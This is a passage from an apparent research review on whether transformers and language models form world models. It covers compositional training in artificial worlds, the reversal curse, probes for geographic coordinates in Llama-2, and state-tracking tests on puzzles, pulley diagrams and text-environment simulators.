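Even with compositional training, transformers need many examples of a rule to infer the transitions they weren't shown. In the composition world, they recovered 2% of the withheld transitions when the training data contained 31 examples of the rule, 24% with 256, 62% with 512, and 93% with 922. A person would probably guess the rule from far fewer. The models also inferred withheld transitions much later than they learned the shown ones. In the inverse world, they had learned every shown transition by step 1,200 but needed about 16,000 steps to get half the withheld ones right.

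The failure on periodic rules, which return to the start after three, four or five repetitions, remains unexplained. The team tried every path length from one to eight, and accuracy stayed at chance even though many of those paths were long enough to complete a loop.

Researchers also haven't settled why hiding one state makes such a difference. Detkov and Thomson suggest that visible intermediate states let a model solve each step locally. On one possible reading, a network may represent state 2 differently as an input and as an answer. A next-state model never has to connect the two representations, but a compositional model does, because it has to use the result of one step as the start of another. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't test this account.

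### Conclusions that depend on other conclusions

In the small example above, the move forward from 3 is also missing. From state 2, forward then right leads to 5 and then 6, so right then forward must also end at 6. Since right leads from 2 to 3, forward must lead from 3 to 6. This argument uses the move from 2 to 5, which was also missing and must be inferred first. Proof depth is the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to reach a transition, where each round can use the results of earlier rounds. The move forward from 2 has depth 1, and the move forward from 3 has depth 2.

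All the results so far concern depth 1. To test longer chains, the team built commutative worlds with withheld transitions at depths 1 to 8 and trained transformers for 1.5 million steps. Compositional models trained on paths of two actions gave these results:

| Proof depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 to 8 | Chance |

Accumulated errors alone would not produce such a steep fall in accuracy. Each inference uses three other transitions. Even if all three were depth-1 conclusions, each right 95% of the time, and the final inference also worked 95% of the time, accuracy at depth 2 would be about 0.95⁴, or 81%. So the models must also be worse at using a conclusion than at using a transition from the training data.

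Longer training paths improved accuracy. With three actions per path, accuracy rose to about 92% at depth 2 and by an average of 19 points at depths 3 to 8. A fourth action added another 14 points at those depths. At the greatest depths, accuracy levelled off at roughly 10% with three actions and 20% with four. The number of training steps was the same, but a longer path contains more predictions, so some of the gain could come from training on more predictions.

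The models also learned the conclusions in order of depth. With four actions per path, they reached half their final accuracy after 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. This might only mean that deeper transitions are harder, so the researchers checked individual transitions at 150 points during training. When a model got a withheld transition right, it had failed to get the necessary premises right in only 3% of cases. When the researchers shuffled which transition was which within each depth, the figure was 11%.

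This suggests that the models derive some conclusions from others, but a different process could produce the same result. A model may represent some regions of a world better than others, and would then tend to get neighbouring transitions right together. Shuffling within a depth removes that clustering as well as any logical dependence. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing a model's answer for one premise and checking whether the conclusion changes too.

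### Camera views and family trees

Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D home where an agent steps left, right, forward or back and sees a new view. The rules hold only approximately here, because furniture blocks some steps. The researchers found the rules by searching the data for different action sequences that usually led from the same starting view to the same final view. About 80% of the time, a step left undid a step right, and stepping forward then right led to the same view as stepping right then forward. They withheld transitions only where no obstacle interfered.

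A model could guess some views without using any geometry, because a step to the left mostly shifts the picture sideways. As a baseline, the team shifted the pixels of the current view and chose the most similar view in the dataset. This baseline serves the same purpose as a probe floor.

| Method | Inverse | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted pixels | 41% | 44% |
| Model that sees the intermediate view | 50% | 51% |
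| Compositional model | 83% | 93% |

Garg's measure of headroom is the share of the gap between the baseline and 100% that a model closes. By this measure, the models that saw the intermediate view closed about 15% and 13% of the gap, and the compositional models closed 71% and 88%. When the team had transformers predict the next state's number instead of its picture, scores fell to chance with next-state training and rose to 94% and 98% with compositional training. The moderate scores in the first comparison therefore probably came from visual similarity.

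The last setting used pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers took relations among 512 people from Wikidata, a public database, gave the people new names, and fine-tuned the models on sentences about them. The next-state version of a path named everyone on it, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The compositional version of that path was "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both datasets also included the single facts. The researchers tested the models on withheld facts, taking the most likely name from the whole group as the answer.

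The next-state wording averaged 1% for predecessor and successor, which are inverses, and for grandparents. The compositional wording reached 45% and 73%, respectively. Neither wording worked for parent and child, which aren't exact inverses because a child of someone's parent may be that person's sibling.

To isolate the effect of siblings, the team built artificial family trees where every parent has one child and, with some probability, a second.

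| Chance of a second child | Accuracy on withheld relations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% or more | 3% or less |

With a 10% chance of a second child, only about 18% of children have a sibling, yet accuracy drops by 36 points. Compositional training seems to work only when a rule has almost no exceptions. A person reading the same family tree wouldn't have this problem, because "Ines is Dana's parent" entails "Dana is a child of Ines" however many siblings Dana has.

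Another weakness of the grandparent result is that the sentence "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" already links Dana to Vera, so the model only has to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent". When the team removed all such shortcut paths for the withheld transitions in an artificial composition world, the accuracy of compositional training fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. Some of the 73% may therefore reflect substituting one phrase for another, but at least in the artificial world, the models could also infer answers without these shortcuts.

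### The reversal curse

Language models were already well known to fail at reversing facts they had learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always appeared with the name first, others always appeared with the description first, and a third group appeared in both orders to show the model that such facts are reversible. They then asked the model questions in both directions.

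| Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't weakly learned the reverse fact and merely preferred another answer. But when the fact was in the prompt, models could easily reverse it. The paper interprets this cautiously, because language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true, and a model might in principle make an inference that never affects its output.

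Tests on real facts gave a similar but less certain result. GPT-4, then a leading model, named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI could check how often the training data linked celebrity to parent and how often it linked parent to celebrity.

In the terms used here, the forward fact is a shown transition, and the reversed fact is a withheld transition that it entails. Guu and colleagues had treated this case as too easy to test. Their databases listed many relations together with their inverses, so they excluded any test question whose inverse fact was in the training data. Their bilinear model can score both directions of a fact with the same matrix, W_r, if the experimenters transpose it for the inverse relation, but a language model has no such link built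 in.

The most direct fix is to train the model on the missing direction too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. The models became much better at answering reversed questions. But this training shows the model the transition that had been withheld, so it doesn't test whether the model would infer it.

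Other repairs train a model to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested which blanks matter. On the invented celebrities, a model trained this way answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly. When the researchers never blanked out the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on this dataset and on the two others where they ran the test. So the model needed training in producing that entity from the rest of the fact.

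They also compared the activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and certain others. The models apparently stored the two directions as separate entries. A nonlinear link between them remains possible, but a correct reversed answer may not come from a single record that covers both directions.

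Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how practice with blanks can carry over to a new word order. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks in any order. In a simplified one-layer version, a word B at position j adds

α_{i,j} Y_{A,B}

to the score of A for a blank at position i. The first factor is how much attention the blank pays to B. The second is how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words stand. Filling the blank in "__ is B" raises Y_{A,B}, and "B is __" uses the same number. But A's support for B is a different number, Y_{B,A}, and it is the one that ordinary left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens. This agrees with the evidence for separate entries.

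Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to train a language model to reverse facts without stating the reversed facts in training. They invented 100 married couples and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on three kinds of statement: "the name of Alice's husband is Bob", "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob". When asked for the wife of Bob, the model was right about half the time, but it was almost never right when trained on only the first kind of statement. When the researchers replaced the second kind with "the name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts.

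That statement is a compositional training path that leads from Alice to her husband and on to his wife without naming Bob. It also includes the tested transition, which Detkov and Thomson exclude from their training paths. The model still has to connect the statement with Bob, but it is given the rule for each couple and doesn't have to extend it from some couples to others. Ma and colleagues had similar success with parents and children, but every parent in their dataset had exactly one child, so their result doesn't conflict with the failure on real family trees.

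*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalise better from facts in a prompt than from the same facts learned by fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned models generalise better when their training data includes inferences made from a prompt. Models can also try to make the inference when they answer a question. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall and combine facts in a written chain of reasoning. On questions that combine two learned facts, the model did about as well as when it had all the facts in its prompt.

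Reasoning in writing let the model chain stored facts together, but pure reversals remained much harder because it still couldn't look up a fact backwards. Its best method was to propose a candidate and check it in the forward direction, for instance by recalling what a celebrity had directed. This worked much better than guessing but worse than having the facts in the prompt, because the model often checked its candidates wrongly.

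### When one-step training does fill the gaps

Next-state training doesn't penalize errors on transitions missing from the training data, so failing on them shows that the model didn't extend the rule, not that it learned anything incorrectly. A model could learn every street it was shown in a city and still fail on the streets left out. It is more interesting to ask why some models infer the missing transitions anyway.

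In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations such as a ÷ b = c, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Each equation works like a transition from a to c, with division by b as the action. After training on half the equations, the network solved the other half almost perfectly. It fitted the training half within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to learn the rest, a delay the paper named grokking. The network trained only on single transitions, and no part of the state was hidden from it.

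The difference may be how much of the data a rule determines. A single formula generates all of the roughly 9,300 entries in the division table. In an inverse world, a model that knows the rule still has to memorise 1,024 random destinations and can infer only the other 1,024. Longer training alone probably isn't enough, since Detkov and Thomson also trained one-step models for 1.5 million steps in the commutative worlds, without success at any depth. Training settings could matter too. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings, and the repair by Ma and colleagues worked well only within a limited range of weight decay.

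Wang and Sun (2025) provide a closer counterexample in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*. They trained ordinary transformers on single facts built from six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included every fact in both directions for one group of entities, but in only one direction for another group. Each entity had its own token. After up to three million training steps, the models usually ranked the right answer to a withheld reversal first or nearly first, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Wang and Sun reported the best result from many points in training, which raises the scores a little, but they are still far above chance.

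So next-state training can teach inverses. Wang and Sun used larger networks, more relations and ten times as many steps as the longest run in the inverse worlds, and any of these might explain the difference. The results still support the narrower claim that, with small networks and one rule per world, compositional training teaches such rules when next-state training doesn't.

When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, the same kind of model fell to 0%. They propose that a transformer forms one representation of a person when reading the name and another when predicting it, and fails to connect the two. A design that predicts the next entity's representation instead of its name recovered much of the ability to reverse facts, which supports their proposal. This design did worse when many entities shared a first or last name. Name length also affected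 the results of Ma and colleagues, whose model reversed nearly all facts about people with one-token names but only 10% when the names had three tokens.

Held-out tests, like the Manhattan metrics, require the tester to know the world's rules in advance. In AI2-THOR, the researchers could find short rules by searching the data, but a model of ordinary text might follow regularities that nobody thought to test.

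A model can also learn the overall structure of a world from single transitions without inferring missing ones. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the links of a large graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The training data contained only pairs of neighbours, yet the first and last points on each path ended up with similar embeddings. After some further training on which path leads to which endpoint, such models could pick the right first step towards endpoints that this training had left out.

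On the large graphs, this worked only if the training data included every link in both directions, so the reversal problem remained. But the embeddings contained information about distant points that questions about single links would not have revealed. Researchers could test the next-state models in the artificial worlds the same way, by comparing the embeddings of states several moves apart.

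## Places on a map: what coordinates inside a language model show

The models in the earlier experiments learned from moves, routes, orbits or invented facts. A language model trained on ordinary text learns about places from many unrelated sentences, few of which give a latitude or longitude. Researchers have tested whether such a model's internal representations still arrange places by location, which they can check against the places' real coordinates.

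In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map from Llama-2, a family of models released by Meta. They compiled three lists of place names: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. The world list includes Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and the New York list includes schools, churches and bridges. They ran each name through a model and saved the model's activations at the name's last token.

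Let A be the table of these activations, with one row per place, and Y the table of true latitudes and longitudes. The linear probe is the set of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The table shows the R² on places not used to train the probe, with activations taken 60% of the way through the layers.

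| Places | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

Nonlinear probes did barely better, reaching 0.926 for places worldwide with the largest model. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name also made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location even when not asked.

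### What the names give away

Some names contain clues to a place's location. About a quarter of the names in the world list include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". To measure how much a probe could learn from spelling alone, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and trained predictors on the counts.

| Places | Floor from spelling | Share of headroom recovered, 7 billion | Share recovered, 70 billion |
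|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |

Spelling accounts for more than half of the raw score for the world and the United States, but the activations still recover 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. For New York, the floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within that interval and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it, so these scores are no evidence that either model has a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but the larger model's better score could equally come from making better use of borough names and street numbers.

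Associations between words carry more information about location than spelling does. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other in text. For example, the vectors of eastern place names are closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors of western ones are closer to those of American university names. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which also distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79. On the same places, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached about 0.89. Its median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

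Unlike Garg's baseline, which uses only the letters of the name, these vectors contain knowledge gained from billions of words. Their success shows that a system can learn rough locations without processing a sentence. This doesn't rule out a map in the language model, which may have learned one from word associations.

### Coordinates or countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised another objection, that the activations might record only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then learn the average latitude and longitude of each country and put every French town in the middle of France. The coordinates would come from the probe's training rather than from the language model.

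Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries, states and boroughs from the probe's training. A place's error was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, withholding a country raised the average error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, withholding a state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and withholding a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. The probe usually put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude.

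Barenholtz's results show that country membership could explain much of the probes' accuracy. Guessing the average position of places in the same country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, predictions from the smallest Llama-2 model correlated with the true coordinates at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz withheld a whole continent, all the probes did worse than always guessing that continent's average position.

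Another of Barenholtz's experiments shows that the model stores some information about where places lie within a country, though static word vectors contain some of that information too. The experiment removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country. A new probe could then no longer predict where in the world a place was, but it ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe probably captured these differences poorly because nearly all the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries.

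### From coordinates to a map

The index of an atlas may give a latitude and longitude for every town. To find how far apart two towns are, a reader still has to do a calculation. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, Δφ and Δλ the differences in latitude and longitude, and r the Earth's radius, the distance is

d = 2r arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2))

Subtracting coordinates doesn't always give the distance between two places. Two Fijian islands at 179° east and 179° west are about 200 km apart, although their longitudes differ by 358 degrees. Finding a route also requires knowing which towns the roads connect, and coordinates don't include that. So recovering both coordinates of every town with a probe doesn't show that any part of the model can work out distances, directions or routes.

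A model that arranged places on a globe would avoid the problem in Fiji. In the blog post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes on a newer Llama model to predict positions in three dimensions. The average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth, after excluding places whose country the model couldn't name. But a probe trained to output a globe may produce one for the same reason the earlier probe produced a flat map. If the activations record which country each place is in, a linear probe can arrange the countries in whatever shape its training targets have.

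Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several shapes. For each shape, they found the linear projection of the activations that best reproduced the distances between cities on that shape, then measured the mismatch on other cities. A sphere fitted best in all three small models they tested, even though the models got only 49% to 55% of the task's answers right.

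Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 cities. Different kinds of question led to differently shaped representations, but training on several kinds made the shapes converge. Park then added new cities by fine-tuning. Some kinds of question made the models generalise worse and store the new cities separately from the existing map, even though the models had originally trained on all seven kinds.

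### Moving a city

To find out whether Llama-2 uses location, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these neurons tracked the locations of both cities and natural landmarks, although no one had trained them on coordinates. Switching one off hurt predictions of the word "Europe" most. For example, in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of "Europe" fell about sevenfold. Switching off another neuron hurt predictions of climate types most.

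This is evidence that the model uses geographic information, but a neuron that helps produce "Europe" might record which region a place is in rather than its position. The published examples are the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, so they don't show how much the neurons matter in ordinary text.

Editing a coordinate is a more direct test. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the activations for city names in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then had it complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Changing the activations so that a probe's reading moved closer to the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving the reading further away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so better coordinates couldn't help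 much. The drop is hard to interpret because moving the activations 80 steps in the wrong direction may have pushed them into a range where the model could do nothing properly.

A more targeted edit replaced Tokyo's coordinates inside the model with those of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier then predicted the country from the model's last layer. Its scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, as expected if coordinates matter, but not by enough to change its answer. In Othello, by contrast, edits to the network's internal board usually changed its whole list of legal moves.

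*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) provides cleaner evidence for numbers. It reports that moving activations along a single direction changed, in small, graded steps, the numeric attributes that models stated about people and places. This does not show that the models have a map, in which moving a city would also change its distance from every other city.

More recent interventions test spatial language instead of stored coordinates. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on unfinished sentences about 249 British places. One version of each sentence said the place was "near the city of", and the others gave a distance, from five to a thousand miles. Copying activations from the "near" sentence into the others shifted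 the predicted city most when the copies replaced the activations at the end of the number in an early layer. The model therefore responds to the stated distance, but these preliminary results don't show whether the cities it predicted were that far away.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers edited a model's internal representation of where objects were in described scenes. The edits changed the answer as intended in 74.3% of 600 cases. They always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Because the researchers made the edits at the last token, just before the answer, the edits may sometimes have promoted the answer word without changing where the model represented the object.

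### Positions or links?

A model might answer spatial questions by storing links such as "B is north of A" and combining them when needed, without storing positions. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, designed an intervention that distinguishes stored links from stored positions, using spatial relationships stated in the prompt.

In one prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. In a second prompt, Beth is Alice's mother, so Carol is Alice's sister. The experimenters copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if it had already encoded Carol's position relative to Alice, but still as Alice's granddaughter if it had stored only the link from Beth to Carol.

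Across 11 models and 14 kinds of relationship, the answers mostly fitted separate links. The main exceptions were in family trees, where some answers moved towards the second prompt. The team could also insert a false fact that changed a model's answers in only one direction. The edited model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, so no single family tree fitted its answers.

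These relationships were new to the model, whereas Paris and Tokyo appeared many times in its training data. The result shows that models can make correct multi-step inferences without a common coordinate system, but it doesn't rule out stored coordinates for familiar cities.

### Do the answers agree?

Researchers can also test for a map by asking a model about locations and comparing its answers. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger gave models points on a grid of latitudes and longitudes and asked whether each was land or water. Plotting the answers produces a map of the world, and those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one of the better maps (Willison, 2025). Few of those exact points can have appeared in the training text with their answers, so the models must infer much of the map from information about nearby places. But the prompt supplies the coordinates, so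 the test doesn't show that a model retrieves and uses them when it is given only a city's name.

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether a model contradicts itself about places. It pairs statements about British electoral wards, such as that one is north of another, close to it or on its border, with their negations. A model that accepts both "close" and "not close" for the same two wards contradicts itself, whatever the true distance. But the contradiction could arise because the model handles negation poorly or because "close" is vague, so it wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had the wards in the wrong place.

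Numerical distances avoid both problems. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 17 models that process both images and text, asking them to estimate two distances in a scene and say which was greater. The proprietary and larger open models almost never contradicted their own estimates. They did worse when the experimenters swapped the viewing position and the object being faced, which should give a mirror-image answer. When the proprietary models had to explore the scene themselves, 10% to 37% of these pairs of answers were inconsistent. For small models, the figure was close to or above the 75% expected by chance. Consistent distances therefore don't guarantee that a model has a layout it can view from any point. However, the test used scenes presented to the models, not places remembered from text.

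Recall is a separate source of error. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) compared models that had to recall where places were with models that could reason from geographic facts in the prompt. Supplying the facts lowered the average error by more than 140 km, and by about 300 km for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model may therefore get a distance wrong because it recalled the wrong coordinates, even if its calculation is correct.

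### Places stay where they are

A probe for the latitude of Paris tests whether a model stores a fact, and there is good evidence that Llama-2 stores such facts for countries and large regions. A world model in the sense used here must also track how actions change a state, which the place-name experiments don't test because the locations are fixed. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this limit and describe their maps as ingredients of a fuller model that could predict causes and effects.

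*TurnBack* (2025) tested models on movement by giving them written routes and asking them to describe the way back. Models often reversed the order of the steps and swapped "north" with "south" and "left" with "right". For a plain list of turns, doing this gives the right answer without tracking the traveller. When asked instead for the final direction on 300 easy routes, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right only about half the time.

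The random-walk taxi model could have an accurate map and still fail to track its own position on it. In an equivalent test of a general-purpose model, researchers would describe a traveller leaving a known city, probe the model for the traveller's position after each step, and then edit that position. If the model uses its coordinates to track movement, the edit should change the destination it predicts without changing where it places the cities.

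## Puzzles and text environments: testing general-purpose language models

A logic puzzle changes with each clue and a text environment changes with each action, whereas the locations of cities stay fixed. Researchers have used both puzzles and text environments to test whether general-purpose language models keep track of a changing state. Most published scores are for models from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

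### One state, two sets of clues

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A puzzle's state is the set of seating plans that the clues allow. Without clues, six plans are possible. The clue "Alice is in seat 2" leaves two, with Bob and Carol in seats 1 and 3 in either order. The clue "Bob is two seats away from Carol" leaves the same two, because only seats 1 and 3 are two apart. After either clue, Bob could still be in seat 1, but Alice could not.

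The team adapted the compression test from the Manhattan experiments. They asked the models whether a further statement was possible and let them reason in writing first, instead of reading token probabilities. They tried five further statements after each pair of equivalent sets of clues, and a model failed if its answers for the two sets differed on any of the five. To measure distinction recall, they used statements that were possible after one set of clues but not after another, and a model had to accept the statement in the first case and reject it in the second. The table shows five of the eight models.

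| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one solution, yet it failed the compression test for 79% of states. Vafa and colleagues write that no model's compression precision was above 40%, but their table lists 53% for Qwen 1.5.

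One disagreement among five statements is enough to fail, so GPT-4's score of 0.21 doesn't mean it contradicted itself on most statements. If its disagreements were independent, it would have given different answers for about 27% of them. Answering by coin flip would score about 0.03 on compression and 0.25 on distinction. GPT-3.5 scored below 0.25 on distinction, so its compression score may come partly from giving the same answer whatever the clues were.

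The two abilities in the table also differ in difficulty. A fully specified puzzle requires a model to find one plan, while the other tests require it to keep track of several possible plans. GPT-4 could have been good at finding one plan but poor at tracking several. It could also have interpreted the clues correctly and then made mistakes in its written reasoning.

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues ran a similar test on conversations, again with older or small models. They made small changes, such as replacing "I left the watermelons there" with "I left the oranges there", and asked yes-or-no questions about who had put what where. On their hand-written set, GPT-3.5 was right about 71% of the time for both original and altered conversations. It got an original and all its altered versions right only 43% of the time, and no model exceeded 49%. This stricter score is bound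 to be lower because it requires several correct answers at once. GPT-3.5 was right on 94% of questions whose answer was no but only 53% of those whose answer was yes, so some of its errors came from a bias toward answering no.

### Counting pulleys

Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people imagine a mechanism at work. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. This is the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 3, a person pulls with a third of the force but has to pull three times as much rope.

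The models received each diagram as source code listing the position of each rope and pulley, not as a picture. The researchers designed ten systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5, then added pulleys that only redirect the rope, so that the number of pulleys no longer determined the answer. They also varied the ceiling height, the rope's thickness and the size of the pulleys, none of which affects the answer. They padded the code with parts that weren't connected to anything, so that all the diagrams had the same number of lines.

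The models gave the right number 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for always answering "3". Their estimates rose with the true advantage, mostly because systems with a larger advantage tend to have more pulleys. Once the researchers accounted for the number of pulleys and the other features, the true advantage had almost no positive effect on three models' estimates and a small one on those of GPT-4o, the newest of the four.

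The number of pulleys, excluding stray ones, predicted the models' answers, while the ceiling height and the rope's thickness made no difference. The prompt had warned the models about stray parts, but they had to work out from the code which parts those were. They seem to have used a local heuristic, "more pulleys, more advantage", that relied on a rough picture of the system.

Two further experiments tested how rough that picture was. In one, the models were shown a working system and a jumble of the same parts, and were asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working system 80.7% of the time, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

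In the other experiment, the parts of the second system were neatly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose the working system only 50.8% of the time on average. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models could roughly represent where the parts were, but perhaps not how the connections transmitted force.

The drop may overstate this weakness. The prompt called both diagrams pulley systems and told the models to treat them as idealised, which suggests that both work. A model that accepted this premise would find the same number of pulleys in each diagram and have no basis for choosing between them, but the researchers marked "equal" as wrong. A more direct test of the connections would have been to ask whether pulling the rope lifts the weight at all.

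### Predicting what an action does

Some researchers train language models to simulate an environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, defines a text world model as one that takes a state and a possible action and describes the resulting state in text. This is the older sense of "world model" from reinforcement learning.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested such models in five environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "open drawer 2". ScienceWorld has simple science experiments, TextWorld has text adventure games, WebShop is an online shop, and StableToolBench imitates software tools. The team prompted general models without further training and compared them with small models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. A prediction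 counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

These figures don't measure well how much the general models understood about what would happen, because an exact match also requires knowing how the environment phrases its responses. A prompted model can learn that phrasing only from the examples. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5's score rose from 13.1% without examples to 49.4% with three. It is unlikely to have learned much science from three examples, so most of the gain probably came from learning the wording.

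Errors may also build up over many steps, even when single-step accuracy is high. At 98.6% accuracy per step, about a third of 30-step episodes would contain at least one wrong prediction. The team therefore had seven general models act as agents inside the world that the fine-tuned model predicted, then replayed their actions in the real environment. The table shows averages over the seven agents.

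| Environment | Success when acting in the real environment | Success in the predicted world | Success when replayed in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The paper's main measure, the last column divided by the first, is between 0.91 and 0.96 for the first three environments and 0.67 for WebShop. So an agent can plan almost as well in the predicted world as in the real one, except in WebShop. The ratio doesn't show that the same plans succeed in both worlds, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

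Results for individual agents show both kinds of error. In TextWorld, all of GPT-4o mini's plans succeeded in the predicted world, but only 69% worked in the real game. In ScienceWorld, 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans succeeded in the predicted world and 58% worked when replayed in the real environment, so at least 12% failed only in the prediction.

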